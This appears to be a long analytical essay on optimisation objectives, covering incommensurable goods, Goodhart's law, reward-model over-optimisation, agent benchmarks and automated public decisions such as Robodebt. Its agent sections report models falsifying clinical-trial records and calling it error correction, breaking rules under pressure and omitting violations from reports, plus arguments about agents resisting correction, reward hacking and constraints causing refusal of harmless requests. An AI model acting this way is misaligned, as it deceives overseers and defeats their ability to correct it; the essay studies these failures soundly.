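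Most of these problems can be solved without changing the standard form. The shirt company can add working conditions to its model, and the authority can set tolls and lanes together. A more basic objection is that some goods cannot be placed on a common scale, so no choice of f could be correct.

### Goods without a common scale

Two goods are incommensurable when no single scale measures both. The American philosopher Ruth Chang has written about the hard choices that result. Suppose someone is deciding between a career in law and one in music, and thinks neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly higher salary for the lawyer, would make that career the better choice. But most people would find the choice just as hard after the raise. So the two careers are not equal, even though neither is better.

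Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless painter she names Talentlessi, and a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, could lead from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. It seems unlikely that one small improvement could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not. If so, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither was more creative and they were not equally creative. John Broome, a British philosopher, explains such cases by vagueness. On his account "better" has no sharp boundary, as "bald" has none, and there may be no fact about which of the two is better.

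Chang's view is a problem for any single objective. Of two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so if f scores the two careers, it must rank one above the other or make them equal. On her view all three rankings are false, however carefully someone measures the careers. A benefits claimant's chance to explain her case to a person may be on a par with a payment that arrives a week sooner. Chang also thinks that people facing options on a par can commit themselves to one and so give themselves a reason to choose it. If software has already picked a winner, they may never notice that they had this choice.

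Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), had a different reason for keeping some things out of the objective. He thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose a mob will kill many people unless officials punish a man they know is innocent. Officials who want to minimise violations of rights should punish him, since one violation would prevent many. A side constraint forbids this because the officials would themselves be violating his rights.

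The standard form can express Nozick's idea quite well. "Do not punish anyone you know to be innocent" is a condition on the official's own decision, x, and the mob's crimes are not part of x. But Nozick left open whether a side constraint may be broken when keeping it would lead to catastrophe. If it may, the constraint is no longer absolute, and someone has to specify how large a catastrophe would justify breaking it.

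### Keeping several scores

Multi-objective methods keep the scores separate instead of combining them on a single scale. They look for the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no score can rise unless another falls. In the bus problem, with one score for each district, all eleven ways of splitting ten buses are on the frontier, because moving a bus always helps one district and harms the other. The method rules out leaving a bus in the garage but little else. Kloumann and Tygert point out that choosing among the options on a frontier is the question of fairness that people wanted to answer.

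The method is still of some use, because it doesn't try to rank options that cannot be ranked and it leaves the hard choice to a person, as Chang would want. That works for a council that plans its buses once a year. But software that decides thousands of claims a day cannot wait for a person to consider each one, so someone has to choose a rule in advance, and choosing the rule raises the same difficulty.

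Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose a rule for AI assistants that gives constraints strict priority over everything else. The system would first discard every action that breaks a constraint, such as one on privacy, legality or deception, and then choose the most helpful of the rest. No amount of helpfulness could make up for a breach of privacy. If no actions were left, or the system couldn't tell which constraints applied, it might ask a question, refuse, or pass the case to a person.

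Zhou and colleagues accept that one score can be enough if it ranks actions much as people would, the action it ranks highest rarely breaks a constraint, and both remain roughly true in unusual or hostile conditions. Tests of computer code often come close to meeting these conditions. Zhou and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum can fail whatever its weights. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document, and the assistant can either write it or first ask whether it may. The document is the user's own in one case and contains someone else's personal data in another. The assistant should write the summary in the first case and ask in the second, but if each action's scores are the same in both cases, a weighted sum must rank the actions the same way each time.

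The proof correctly shows that no weighting can make up for missing information, which is a useful warning to anyone who hopes to fix a bad objective by adjusting the weights. But the result is narrower than it may seem, because a score that accounted for whose data the document contained could get both cases right, as the paper acknowledges.

Strict priority has its own difficulties. If the city gave riders in the sparse district strict priority and wanted as many of them as possible, it would send all ten buses there. Strict priority leaves room for other aims only when the first demand has an upper limit, such as three buses. Risk is harder to handle because almost any answer has some tiny chance of revealing private information, so a rule against all such risk would forbid nearly every answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow constraints that need only hold with a certain probability.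 But raising the permitted risk from one in a million to one in a thousand gives up some privacy for more helpfulness, which is the kind of exchange strict priority was supposed to prevent. They also concede that broad constraints may make a system refuse harmless requests, and that they have not settled who should have authority to define the objectives.

Defenders of a single objective can reply that every choice implies a trade-off, even an unstated one. Each bus that the council reserves for the sparse district carries 40 people instead of the 100 it could have carried elsewhere. The council must therefore value a rider there at least two and a half times as much as a rider elsewhere, and on this view it would do better to say so.

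The bus example suggests that this reading is hasty. Suppose the dense district grows until each bus there could carry 200 people. A council that believes nobody should be without a service will still reserve three buses for the sparse district, so its implied weight will rise from 2.5 to 5 although its opinion has not changed. A council that really counted sparse riders triple would have sent all ten buses to the sparse district before the growth and would send all ten to the dense district after it. A single implied weight hides this difference between the councils' views. Options on a par raise a similar doubt. If law and music are on a par, someone who picks law has not shown that she values it more, since she could have picked music without making a mistake.

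The reply is more useful as a check on waste. A second city might lose only 50 riders in its dense district, instead of 100, by reserving a bus that again carries 40 people in the sparse one. A government that moved one reserved bus from the first city's quota to the second's would gain 50 riders overall, with no change in the total for sparse districts. If that total is all it cares about in sparse districts, it should make the change. But the people who lose their bus in the first city gain nothing from a new one elsewhere, so if the government thinks each district has a claim of its own, the different implied weights don't indicate a mistake.

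### A tax system that learns

People can also object to an optimiser whose objective is clear and widely shared. Mökander and Schroeder imagine a country that has agreed to reduce economic inequality and gives the task to an AI system. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and shifts towards those that produce a higher numerical reward. In this case, it tries out changes to the tax rules on real taxpayers, and the reward rises as inequality falls.

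Policymakers would have to settle three things beforehand. First, they would have to define the goal, perhaps with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality across a whole population, or the Palma ratio, which divides the income share of the richest tenth by that of the poorest 40%. Second, they would have to decide what the system may change, such as tax rates, exemptions and credits. Third, they would have to give it data detailed enough to show how individuals react to each change. The system would not account for anything outside its goal and constraints, so Mökander and Schroeder suggest a constraint to stop it from making people equal by making everyone poor.

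They do not recommend such a system, and they note that even Sweden lacks the data for it. But *The AI Economist* (2022), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, describes a simulation of something close, in which taxpayers and the government both learn from experience. The resulting policies gave higher social welfare than standard ones.

Mökander and Schroeder find three problems that would remain even if the system worked perfectly. It would sacrifice other political values, above all freedom, for equality. It would treat people as sources of revenue whose behaviour it can adjust, overriding their sense that they pay tax because they owe something to one another. And by shaping what people want, it would undermine the idea that they determine their own lives.

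Constraints could reduce the first drawback. A country that cares about freedom could cap tax rates or forbid experiments on people without their consent. The third drawback is harder to deal with, because the standard form relies on people to choose the objective and uses the software only to find the means. If the software also changes what citizens want, it influences the people who are supposed to judge whether the objective is still right. Governments already do this to some extent, as Mökander and Schroeder admit, since every tax system affects how people feel about paying tax, but this system would use constant experiments to learn which changes work.

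They weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of an explicit goal. If a tax moves money from households just below the richest tenth to households in the middle, the Gini index falls but the Palma ratio stays the same, because it compares only the richest tenth with the poorest 40%. A party can promise "less inequality" without saying whether that change counts, but a programmer has to specify whether it does.

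### Can an optimiser follow a norm?

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that optimising systems cannot respond to norms, however well people specify the objective. A norm is a standard such as "do not assert what you have no evidence for", which applies even in situations that no list of rules covers. To follow one, Sarma says, a system must treat some boundaries as fixed, whatever it would gain by crossing them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, because crossing is forbidden and not because stopping scores higher. Sarma compares an autopilot with a pilot in a storm. When the instruments give contradictory readings, the autopilot keeps calculating, while the pilot recognises that nobody should fly by them.

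Sarma's argument is aimed mainly at large language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single number, and training adjusts the first model to raise that number. Accuracy, politeness and safety are therefore all measured on one scale. If accuracy adds 100 points to the score, Sarma argues, the system will give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only adds another weight to the score, which would explain why a cleverly worded request can still get round the refusal.

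Sarma is probably right about some of these weaknesses, but the general argument covers only systems whose every step is "exhaustively determined" by maximising an objective, and language models may not fit that description. Training pushes a model towards a higher score, but the trained model normally writes an answer by calculating probabilities for the next word and picking one, often partly at random. It doesn't work out the reward for each possible answer and choose the highest. Sarma replies that the answers still come from what the model learned by maximising reward. That is true, but it doesn't mean the model is maximising reward when it writes them.

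Sarma makes this distinction to defend human beings. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but they do not constantly calculate it, and they evolved mechanisms that can override an immediate reward. If selection can produce a creature that follows norms, it is hard to see why training could not, in principle, produce a system that does. This would not show that any present model follows norms. Whether one does depends on what training has built inside it, which cannot be determined from definitions alone.

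The argument also doesn't adequately account for constraints on optimisation. If the rule is s ≥ 3, no number of riders in the dense district can justify giving up the third bus. Sarma dismisses such limits as management from outside, and says that putting goals in strict order only hides an exchange rate, because a system must decide when it has enough of the first goal to start on the second. That is true of orderings with a threshold. In a pure ordering the second goal only breaks ties, and the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that when both goals vary continuously, no single numerical score can represent such an ordering.

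The failures Sarma cites, such as invented legal citations and flattery, do not settle the matter either. People also invent things and flatter each other, and Sarma counts those as lapses by agents who could have done better. The same behaviour in a model proves that it lacks the ability only if one has already accepted the argument about its design.

Sarma has a better point about written limits. A filter with a list of forbidden outputs reliably blocks everything on the list, and for someone whose medical records are on it, it hardly matters whether the software understands privacy. But the filter will let through anything nobody thought to list, while a person who understood the reason for the list might stop it.

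## When a measure is pursued too hard

A flawed objective may do little harm while nobody pursues it very hard. People have always worked towards imperfect targets, and most organisations cope with them. One argument for worrying more about AI is that it optimises harder, which makes flaws that were tolerable dangerous. "Harder" can mean that software searches more options, that training pushes a model further towards a high score, or that someone presses an agent to finish a task regardless of obstacles.

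### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that patterns in economic statistics tend to break down when the authorities rely on them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. A measure that stands in for what someone actually wants is called a proxy. Past health spending, for example, may be a proxy for medical need. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the link between a proxy and the goal can fail.

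Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest applicant is probably not the best player. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the size of the effect in a simple case. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance, an option that scores 10 points above the mean will, on average, have a true value only 5 points above the mean. With noise of this kind, choosing a higher-scoring option still raises the true value on average, but by less than the score suggests.

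Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Wind gauges may predict storm damage well on ordinary days but read too low in winds beyond their design limits, so the damage is worse than predicted. In causal Goodhart, acting on the relationship changes it. A company might build windmills where its model predicts strong wind. If it builds too many, they slow the wind down, and even a model that was perfectly accurate before becomes wrong. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. According to a possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

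A larger search can make some of these failures much worse. Suppose the true values of a set of options lie between 0 and 10, with an average of 5. The scores are nearly right, except that a fault gives one option in a million a score of 1,000. A search of 100 options has a one in 10,000 chance of including a faulty score, so the winner will almost certainly be good. A search of ten million options will include about ten faulty scores, and one of those will win. That winner is worth 5 on average, the same as an option picked at random, if the fault affects good and bad options equally, and less if it mainly affects bad ones.

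El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of its error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. The law is more likely to hold when the errors have long tails. An average error rate therefore doesn't show whether a harder search is dangerous.

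### Leaving something out

Another problem, besides noise, is that an objective can omit something people value. Suppose a school divides ten hours a week between tested subjects (x hours) and everything else (y hours), and the value of its timetable is U = ln x + ln y. The logarithms make each extra hour of either kind worth less than the one before. But the school's objective is x alone, because only test results appear in the league tables.

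| Tested hours (x) | Other hours (y) | True value (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The objective helps at first, and anyone who judged it only by the test results at one and five hours would trust it. By nine hours the whole gain is gone, and going from nine hours to 9.9 does about twice as much damage as going from five to nine.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which people value several attributes and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot is given an objective that rises with some of these attributes and omits at least one. It raises the objective as far as the world allows, and nobody corrects it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at the lowest level it can reach.

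How much harm this does depends on a further condition. For any level of wellbeing, the theorem requires the set of all possible states at least that good to be compact, which roughly means that going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or something worse. If this holds for every level, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually pushes people's wellbeing below any given level. This happens whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method the robot uses. Without the condition, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete objective to the limit without this result.

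The timetable behaves the same way. If the other subjects can shrink to a hundredth of an hour, U falls to −2.30, and it keeps falling without limit as they approach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends content, where the designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Whichever two of these the objective includes, people eventually end up worse off than at the start.

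The theorem's conclusion can fail when its assumptions don't hold, though. If the law reserves three hours for untested subjects, the school stops at seven hours of tested subjects and three of untested ones, where U is 3.04, close to the best possible. If an hour is worth the same whichever subject it goes to, so that U = x + y, then ignoring y doesn't lower U. The theorem also doesn't show how soon the harm comes, and a system that stops optimising early may do only good.

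A defender of optimisation might add that it also creates resources. If the total grew from 10 to 100 while other subjects shrank to 0.1, U would be 2.30, slightly above its starting value. But splitting the larger total equally would raise U to 7.82. People in such a world might truthfully say that life had improved, even though they had missed most of the improvement that the growth made possible.

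An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means, as if it were an end, can lead to severe misalignment. Suppose reaching a goal earns 100 points but is always followed by 99 periods with no reward, an average of 1 point per period. If the objective also gives 5 points for every period spent on a useful preliminary step, the highest score comes from staying at that step forever. Efficiency is a means too, so an objective that rewards it directly, in addition to the result, can go wrong in the same way.

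### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model predicts how people would rank answers and is used as a proxy for what they prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the team used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its score from the large one, which they treated as the true score. The true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

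In one version of the experiment the language model wrote n answers to each question and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it has vanished. The team fitted this formula to results with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different formula with the same rise and fall.

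Larger reward models and more data both helped, although reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than the one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their peaks at almost the same distance. This counts against the idea that more capable systems must exploit their objectives more, but the experiment compared only two sizes, both tiny by present standards.

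The effect persists in later models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds it across training methods and model sizes. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a severe case in a model trained for legal reasoning. On 320 test questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The decline began after very little optimisation. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy score rose while accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50% to 33%.

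Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, pushing further brings no more benefit and risks harm. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the humans, fitted the formula closely.

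Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so if K is large enough, the best achievable gain rises by only about 41%. Better measures allow more optimisation, but on this evidence each further step requires an enormous increase in data. The theory assumes, however, that people choose all the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers are good or which questions will come up later.

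### A limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers of general-purpose AI should set a limit on optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier proposals of this kind, including quantilisers, which choose at random from among the better options.

Maier and colleagues start from the fact that training never produces a model that fully meets its objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are limited and training stops before reaching the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want, so a discrepancy always remains. The results of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, along with later work, suggest that the tail of its distribution determines whether further optimisation helps or harms. To know the tail, developers would have to write down their true goal mathematically,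 and if they could do that they would not need a proxy. They therefore cannot tell in advance at what point further optimisation will start to do harm.

They may also be unable to turn back after passing it. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, so Maier and colleagues expect strong optimisation to favour agents that do both and resist correction. The researchers suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

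The first part of this argument is convincing, since nobody has a perfect objective or a perfect training method. But a discrepancy can exist without a dangerous tail. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" because human preferences are complex and errors can grow in many directions that the objective doesn't constrain. That is a reason for caution, but the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, and nobody has shown that real systems belong to the harmful ones.

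Developers also don't always need to know the breaking point in advance. They can have people judge fresh answers during training and stop when the answers get worse, as someone checking the legal model's accuracy could have done by step 45. This works when the decline is gradual and reversible. *Embedded Agency* warns that extremal Goodhart may occur with little or no warning, and an agent that resisted correction would make the decline irreversible. The case for setting a limit beforehand therefore depends mostly on the claim that an agent would resist correction.

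Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects that claim for language models. He argues that they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, because they are not living things that must maintain themselves, and that they absorb human values along with knowledge from the text they learn from. He adds that a system that really tried to maximise a separate utility function over the whole world would have to evaluate more combinations of events than any computer could. He accepts that systems exploit loopholes in their rewards, but thinks the real task is to make models apply the values they have learned.

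His argument makes a machine with one alien goal less plausible. But even without evaluating every possible future, a system can find that avoiding interruption helps with its current task, and it could learn this from people, who also dislike interruption.

The proposal is also hard to put into practice, because Maier and colleagues give a reason to set a limit but no way of working out where it should be. If the breaking point can't be located, nobody can tell how large a safety margin a given limit leaves. A strict limit might give up useful medicine or science for no gain in safety, and a loose one might already be past the breaking point.

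### Agents under pressure

The experiments so far concern training. Researchers have also tested how finished agents act when a target conflicts with a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and logistics. Each gives an agent a task, a performance target, and ethical, legal or safety limits. In one, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or falsify records. One model changed the records of the patients who did not qualify and described this as correcting errors.

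Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for nine of them. In half the runs the instructions required the result, and in the other half they only made clear that a good result mattered. Models often broke limits even under the softer instructions. GPT-5.5 did so in 25.0% of those runs, compared with 17.5% of the runs where the result was required. Newer models were not reliably better than earlier ones from the same product families, as the rate rose in four families and fell in five.

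Li and colleagues warn that these rates are not estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use. The scenarios are designed so that the target conflicts with the rules, and some contain loopholes. Both versions include a target, so comparing them cannot show how the agents would have behaved without one.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of pressure more directly. It placed 12 open models in simulated organisations and gave them 97 kinds of task that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. The agent could always comply by leaving the task unfinished and reporting back. Some runs only gave the agent the task, while others also told it to finish and sent it back to work up to six times when it stopped. This pressure raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had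 stated the same rule in the instructions.

Pressure increased violations, but where the rule appeared mattered more. Under pressure, stating the rule in the instructions instead of a document cut violations by 35 percentage points, about three times what the pressure had added. In 98.3% of the violations of documented rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it began using the work tools, so ignorance was not the cause. The models also differed greatly. Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke documented rules in 89.7% of runs, but GLM 5.3 did so in only 1.0%, which shows that pursuing a goal does not inevitably lead an agent to override rules.

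### Whether correction can keep pace

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the mistake is to give machines fixed objectives at all. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and treat people's behaviour as evidence about them.

Such a machine would often have a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it estimates that a plan is equally likely to do 20 units of good or 10 of harm. Going ahead would do 5 units of good on average. If it asks first, and people know the answer, it will go ahead only when the plan is good, which raises the average to 10. So it should ask, even though the plan would do good on average. It no longer has this reason if asking itself does more than 5 units of harm, or if people give the wrong answer more than a third of the time. The benefit of asking also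 shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. At 90% certainty that the plan is good, asking adds only 1 unit, though the machine's confidence may be mistaken.

A machine's uncertainty about what people value helps only if it covers the things that matter to them. A machine that plans the school's timetable might be unsure how much parents value arithmetic compared with reading, and ask them. If it has never considered that they might value music, it will cut music without asking. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose that a system work out which objectives apply in each situation before it optimises, but it could overlook music at that stage too.

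Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do well with incomplete objectives if they keep revising them. In the worst case, a robot might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot sacrifices attributes left out of its objective only as far as that objective requires, people can give it the attributes they currently care about most and update the list as conditions change. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others, the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates, and it doesn't interfere with the updates.

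The timetable shows why speed matters, even when the objective and the reviewers stay the same. A school that starts with one tested hour and reviews the results after each added hour will stop at five. If it adds eight hours before the first review, it ends at nine, with no gain. If it adds 8.9, the value has fallen below zero by that review.

Reviewers also need to know what happened. Lee and colleagues found that agents often failed to disclose violations in their final reports, so a manager who read only the report would often have missed them. A full record of the agent's actions makes checking easier. Li and colleagues gave such records to four AI judges, and in 96.5% of runs at least three agreed on whether the agent had committed a deliberate violation. Models also often judged their own actions to be wrong afterwards, which suggests that software can detect many of these violations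 even when the agent committing them does not stop.

If developers then train agents to satisfy the judges, the judges' verdicts also become a proxy. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, doubling the useful amount of optimisation, K, requires squaring the number of comparisons, such as from 10,000 to 100 million. People might need fewer if they collected new comparisons wherever the current system goes wrong, which the formula does not allow for. How many fewer is unknown, and people would have to find the mistakes before the system changed.

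## Automated decisions about people

The person affected by a wrong decision is often the first to notice it. A claimant knows which months she worked, and a patient knows which treatments have already failed. The decision procedure determines whether they can get that information to someone able to act on it. Such procedures take staff and time, so they are an obvious thing to cut when an organisation automates to save money.

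### What a correct decision can lack

If a public office had software that decided every case correctly at almost no cost, people might still want reasons, a hearing, an appeal, an official accountable for the result, and the possibility of mercy. Any of these that they no longer wanted would have been valuable only because it reduced errors.

An appeal is a fresh decision by someone with the power to reverse the first one. If the first decision is always right, the only appeals worth bringing are those that challenge the rule itself. Reasons, meaning the facts and rules that led to the decision, keep more of their value than appeals do. A rejected borrower needs them to know what to change before applying again, and a citizen needs them to argue that the rule is bad. A hearing lets people put their case before the official decides. Its main use is to bring out facts that no database contains,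 but many people would want one even if nothing they said could change the result.

Mercy means treating someone less harshly than a correctly applied rule allows, so it cannot reduce errors. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, reports that American judges who override a risk score often do so for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. But if youth is a reason for leniency in every case, the designers could add it to the rule, and the judges were correcting a defective objective rather than showing mercy. Pure mercy, which no rule requires, is harder to defend in a public office because the next defendant with the same record may not receive it.

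An official answers for a decision when someone can demand a justification and impose a penalty if the decision was bad. This encourages care and so reduces errors. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka thinks people are also entitled to have a human make some decisions about them, even if an AI system would always reach the same conclusion as an expert. She appeals to recognition respect, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall described as the respect due to people simply because they are moral agents. In her view, someone facing life in prison, or refused cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for their life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka adds that judges who must pass sentence themselves keep having to ask whether the law is right, and that a society may stop asking this if it leaves sentencing to software.

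Susienka's argument is strongest for judges and doctors, who already have duties to the person in front of them. It is weaker where she objects to statistical reasoning itself because, in her view, probabilities reveal nothing about an individual. A surgeon who ignored survival rates would be reckless, even if she treated the patient with respect. The right Susienka defends is also expensive, because a clerk who refuses claims without reading them shows the claimants no respect, and reading each claim takes staff time. She therefore limits the right to some high-stakes decisions and leaves the exact boundary to public debate.

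Having customers deal with a person is not enough either if that person has no power to decide. *The Emotional Risk Posed by AI (Artificial Intelligence) in the Workplace* (Danielsen, 2023) describes a study of a large German bank that gave its loan decisions to a system called CleverLoan. Default rates fell, as the managers had hoped. But the loan consultants, who had regarded these decisions as their main task, now passed on decisions they could not change. They lost skills as well as responsibility.

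### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Before then, the government compared claimants' reported income with their tax records, and officials investigated the 20,000 most extreme mismatches. *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains that these officials looked for other evidence before telling anyone about a debt. The new software treated every mismatch as an overpayment. Claimants who disagreed had to prove their case, sometimes with records from seven years earlier, and if they did not reply, the system automatically passed the debt to a collection agency.

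The calculation was wrong because benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the software used an average of the tax office's figure for the whole year. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of 600 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income of 26,000 averages 1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 200, the software calculates that she was entitled to only 200 a fortnight and must repay 5,200, although she owes nothing. For people like her, averaging could only overstate what they owed, because it moved earnings from the months when they worked to the months when they claimed benefits.

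The Australian government promised to withdraw about A$1.763 billion in debts based on averaging and to refund about A$751 million it had recovered from 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, puts the total number of people who received false debts at about 433,000, while the prime minister said it was about 526,000 in a July 2023 transcript, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

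That month a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, published its findings. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quoted the Commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission found that Scott Morrison, as social services minister, had failed to make sure the proposal was lawful or that Cabinet knew what it involved. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

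The scheme failed even as a way to save money. Ministers had promoted it as a way to recover A$1.7 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The Commission estimated that it cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. That estimate predates a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in further compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, which together would nearly double the loss.

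Robodebt involved no AI, and its central calculation was a division any clerk could have done, so it is poor evidence that software judges worse than people. But it shows what can happen when an organisation counts only its own costs. Letters were cheap to send because claimants did the investigating, and the evenings they spent searching for old payslips did not appear in any budget.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts, but it continued for almost three more years. Staff had also objected. Shorten, the minister for government services, praised Colleen Taylor, a frontline worker who had taken her concerns to the head of her department. The government had the information it needed, but the people who had it could not make anyone act on it. So an appeal is a weak safeguard unless an official must answer for the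 whole scheme. A claimant who wins an appeal cancels only one debt, and the software keeps producing others by the same method.

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would require agencies to act on the values above. The Commission recommended that an agency that automates decisions give people a clear path to review, explain the process in plain language, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended giving people ample opportunity to challenge a debt before it is sent for collection. Finally, it wanted the agency to identify tribunal cases with wider legal significance and bring them to senior officials, so that one person's appeal could correct a mistake for everyone affected.

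### Patients and contracts

People cannot appeal against a decision they do not know about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is a study of commercial software that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, as a proxy for their need for care. A patient it ranked too low would not have received an offer of extra care, and would have had no reason to suspect that a computer was involved.

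The software predicted cost accurately for both Black and white patients, and it did not use race. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost and reduced the bias by 84%.

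This case supports the view that a better objective can solve much of the problem. It also shows that accurate predictions are little evidence that a system works well, since the software was good at predicting the wrong quantity. The researchers found the fault only because they had the patients' health records as well as their scores.

In 2025 software helped to select contracts for possible cancellation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025), by the investigative news organisation ProPublica, reports that an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, wrote the tool despite having no experience of health care or government. The tool gave a language model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and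 a prompt to classify it as "munchable" or not. "Munchable" meant that the department could do without the contract or do the work itself.

The tool listed more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The engineer told reporters that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. It is unclear how much the list influenced each cancellation, so these cases don't prove that AI ended useful work.

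The tool's design was faulty regardless of what happened afterwards, because it often got a contract's cost wrong and could not have determined the contract's benefit from the opening pages of a legal document. An experienced hospital manager could have explained within minutes what the sequencing device was for. But consulting a manager about every contract would have taken longer, and a team under orders to cut quickly had a strong incentive to skip this step.

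### The critique of predictive optimisation

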